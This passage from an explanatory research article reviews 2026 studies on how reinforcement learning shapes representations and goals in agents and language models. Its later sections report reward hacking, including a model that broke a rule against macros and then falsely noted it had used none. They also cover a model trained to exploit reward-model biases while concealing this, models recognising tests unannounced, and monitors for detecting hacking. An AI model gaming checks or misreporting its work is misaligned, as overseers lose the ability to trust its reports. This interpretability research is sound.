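The trees matched a neural network at balancing a pole and did better in one of the grid tasks. But at landing a spacecraft, they scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for the network.

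Training a neural network first and then fitting a tree to its behaviour can avoid this limit during training, but the tree may be a poor copy. In a pendulum swing-up task, the network scored −191, while a tree fitted to it scored −854 and a smaller one −1,251. Reading the rules of such a tree would give little assurance about the network's goal.

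## Do the findings hold for language models acting as agents?

Most of the networks described so far started from scratch, so they learned what to distinguish by playing the game or solving the maze. A large language model, by contrast, first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics or programming. Before the reinforcement learning begins, the model already has representations of keys, doors and mazes, because people write about them.

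When a language model acts as an agent, it receives a description of its surroundings as text and replies with an action, also as text. Similar appearance then means similar wording instead of similar pixels. The same maze might be presented as a drawing made of keyboard characters or as a list of connected rooms. Each move has the same consequences either way, so a representation that followed bisimulation exactly would be the same for both formats.

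### What reinforcement learning changes

An agent that starts from scratch can find rewards by trying random actions, but a language model would almost never solve a mathematics problem by choosing random words. Its success therefore depends on what it already tends to write. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that success depends on whether the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

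Two studies of mathematics training suggest that reinforcement learning also leaves most of a model's representations in place. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before, during and after reinforcement learning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training it on all three stages together kept each feature's direction the same throughout. The representations changed slightly and gradually, with the largest changes in the late layers. Features for arithmetic signs, step breaks and mathematical notation grew stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

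Adding the strengthened features to the base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Short training therefore mostly taught the model to put answers it could already reach into the required format. Another 2,000 training steps improved its reasoning somewhat, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to 40.8%.

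In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate worked solutions to the same problems. Imitation introduced many features that the base model lacked, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the existing ones. They also found a small set of features that were stronger in the reinforcement-trained model on questions that only it answered correctly. Switching these features off made it fail 14–46% of those questions, depending on the model and the test, and amplifying them let the base model answer 12–56% of the questions correctly.

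Both effects are weaker evidence than they seem. The trained model had answered every question correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. Changing random features instead would show how much of each effect is specific to the chosen features, but the main results don't include that comparison.

Neither study trained a model to act in an environment or measured which situations it represented similarly, so both leave open whether reinforcement learning makes a language model group situations by their consequences. Language models do seem to encode some of the information this would require. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies individual units whose activations predict the expected value of the current state, and others that predict how wrong that estimate turns out to be at each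 reasoning step. Value can therefore be decoded, but it might have little influence on which states the model represents similarly.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict how environments respond to actions, then checked the predictions the model wrote in its reasoning while working at a command line. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before this training to 78.3% after it, so the model could already predict most of these consequences. In one case, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before the server read the setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed a different setting. The test covers only steps where the model wrote down a prediction, and it doesn't show how the model's activations are organised.

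### One maze described in six ways

Halvagal and colleagues directly tested how a language model organises its representations of states, using the same similarity analysis as for their DQN and PPO agents. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion weights, a text description of a maze with 15 randomly numbered places arranged as a branching tree. The prompt also named a start and a goal. For every possible start, they recorded the model's activations just after the start's number. They did not train the model on the maze, so the experiment doesn't show how learning this task by reinforcement would affect its representations.

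The six descriptions included a drawing of the tree, an ordered list of connections and a shuffled list. In all six, places with the same best action had similar representations, as in PPO. This similarity was already present in early layers, where the model has probably done little route-finding, so part of it may have a simpler cause.

Homomorphic places in this tree always lie at the same depth, so a model that represented only depth would seem to group them. To control for this, they were compared with places at the same depth in general. Their representations were more similar than that baseline when the prompt drew the tree and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the connections in order, but not with the other four formats.

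Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the model can extract the maze's structure when the prompt makes it explicit. Nearness in the text could produce the same pattern, though, because homomorphic places in this maze always belong to the same branch and so appear close together in the drawing and the ordered list. Comparing places at equal depth doesn't rule this out. Only 8 of the maze's 105 pairs of places are homomorphic, so the result also rests on few cases. Under either explanation, the model's grouping depended on how the prompt presented the maze, even though every format contained the same information about where each move leads.

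### A rough map and a short plan

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received a grid as text, with one symbol for each square, and chose one step at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to dense mazes.

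The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. A mirrored grid is the same task with its actions relabelled, so the model's behaviour was consistent with this homomorphism. The model could still represent a grid and its mirror image quite differently.

The researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from the activations at the end of the prompt. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe correctly identified 75.7% of squares and a linear probe 39.1%. Even on the largest grids, the nonlinear probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. It identified walls less reliably. The activations therefore contained a rough map of the grid.

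Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The table compares activations from before and after the model wrote its reasoning.

| Quantity decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares (accuracy) | 75% | 60% |
| Next move (accuracy) | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance to the goal (linear probe, R²) | 0.42 | 0.47 |

For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning predicted the moves better than those from after it, though the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout of the grid towards the next action, which would bring it closer to action similarity. But the distance to the goal, which determines the best achievable value in this task, was about as easy to decode after the reasoning as before.

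A decoded sequence of moves also may not be a stored plan like the Sokoban network's. If the activations encode that the goal is below and to the right, a probe can predict "down" or "right" from that alone.

To test whether the model acted on its map, the researchers calculated the best moves on each decoded grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible for fairly open grids, where the share of such mistakes reached 88.4%, but less so for the densest mazes, where it fell to 37.4%. Several of the four possible moves can be optimal in an open grid, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance.

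The causal evidence is weak. The researchers moved the agent or the goal, then copied activations from the run on the altered grid into the run on the original. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, even at the positions in the text where the probes worked. Copying all layers at once did change it when done at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. But replacing all the model's activations at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing it another grid. The model may store the map in several layers, or it may not use the information the probes found.

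### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also put objects in the grid that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

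A useless key changes neither the rewards nor the effect of any move, so the grid with the key is bisimilar to the same grid without it. An agent that responded only to consequences would have no reason to prefer the key's route. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. They did not test this explanation, and their probes did not look for the key. But the result suggests that a language model can be drawn to an object because of what people have written about it, a source of wrong goals that agents trained from scratch don't have.

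### Detecting reward hacking during an answer

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by filling an answer with words that an automatic grader looks for. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect it while a model was still writing. They took a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which version had produced an activation, based on the activation's sparse-autoencoder features.

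They tested the classifier on new versions whose training data contained 5–90% reward hacking, and compared its outputs with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If 82% of the answers were hacks, a classifier that flagged every answer would score 0.90. The classifier may also have learned other differences between the two sets of training examples, such as style.

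The signal tended to be strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so the monitor can't be relied on for an early warning in every model. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would stop the hacking, and they describe some of their evidence as correlational. At best, the monitor detects behaviour that is already under way and resembles known examples. It doesn't identify the goal behind that behaviour or predict what the model would pursue in other situations.

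### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a short text, and another turns the text back into a vector (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards the two copies for reproducing the original vector, but not for writing a true description. The texts often contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the original passage never mentions. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes that recur in the texts for neighbouring words, and check those themes by other means.

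The descriptions passed one check especially clearly, by helping to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

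In another case, which involved reward hacking during training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. To test whether such descriptions can reflect information a model uses, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

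This is causal evidence, but the behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt and seemingly could not be reproduced through the public version of the model. The formula was also in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the model responds to a reward described there, but does not show which goal it acquired in training.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. The descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and shifting the activations towards awareness of a test raised it. This is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks the model's recognition of tests, but the measure doesn't reveal a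 goal. Test recognition matters for studying goals because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The most direct test of a learned goal used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

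An automated investigator, itself a language model, then had to find the root cause of the misbehaviour. It could do this without access to the training data when it had the descriptions, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions linked separate habits to a common motive, which is much closer to finding a learned goal than flagging one bad answer would be. But the choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

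This motive was also unusually easy to put into words, because it was stated explicitly in the training documents. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the wall from reward alone. A language model that acquired a goal that way might not have a ready description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to verbalise.
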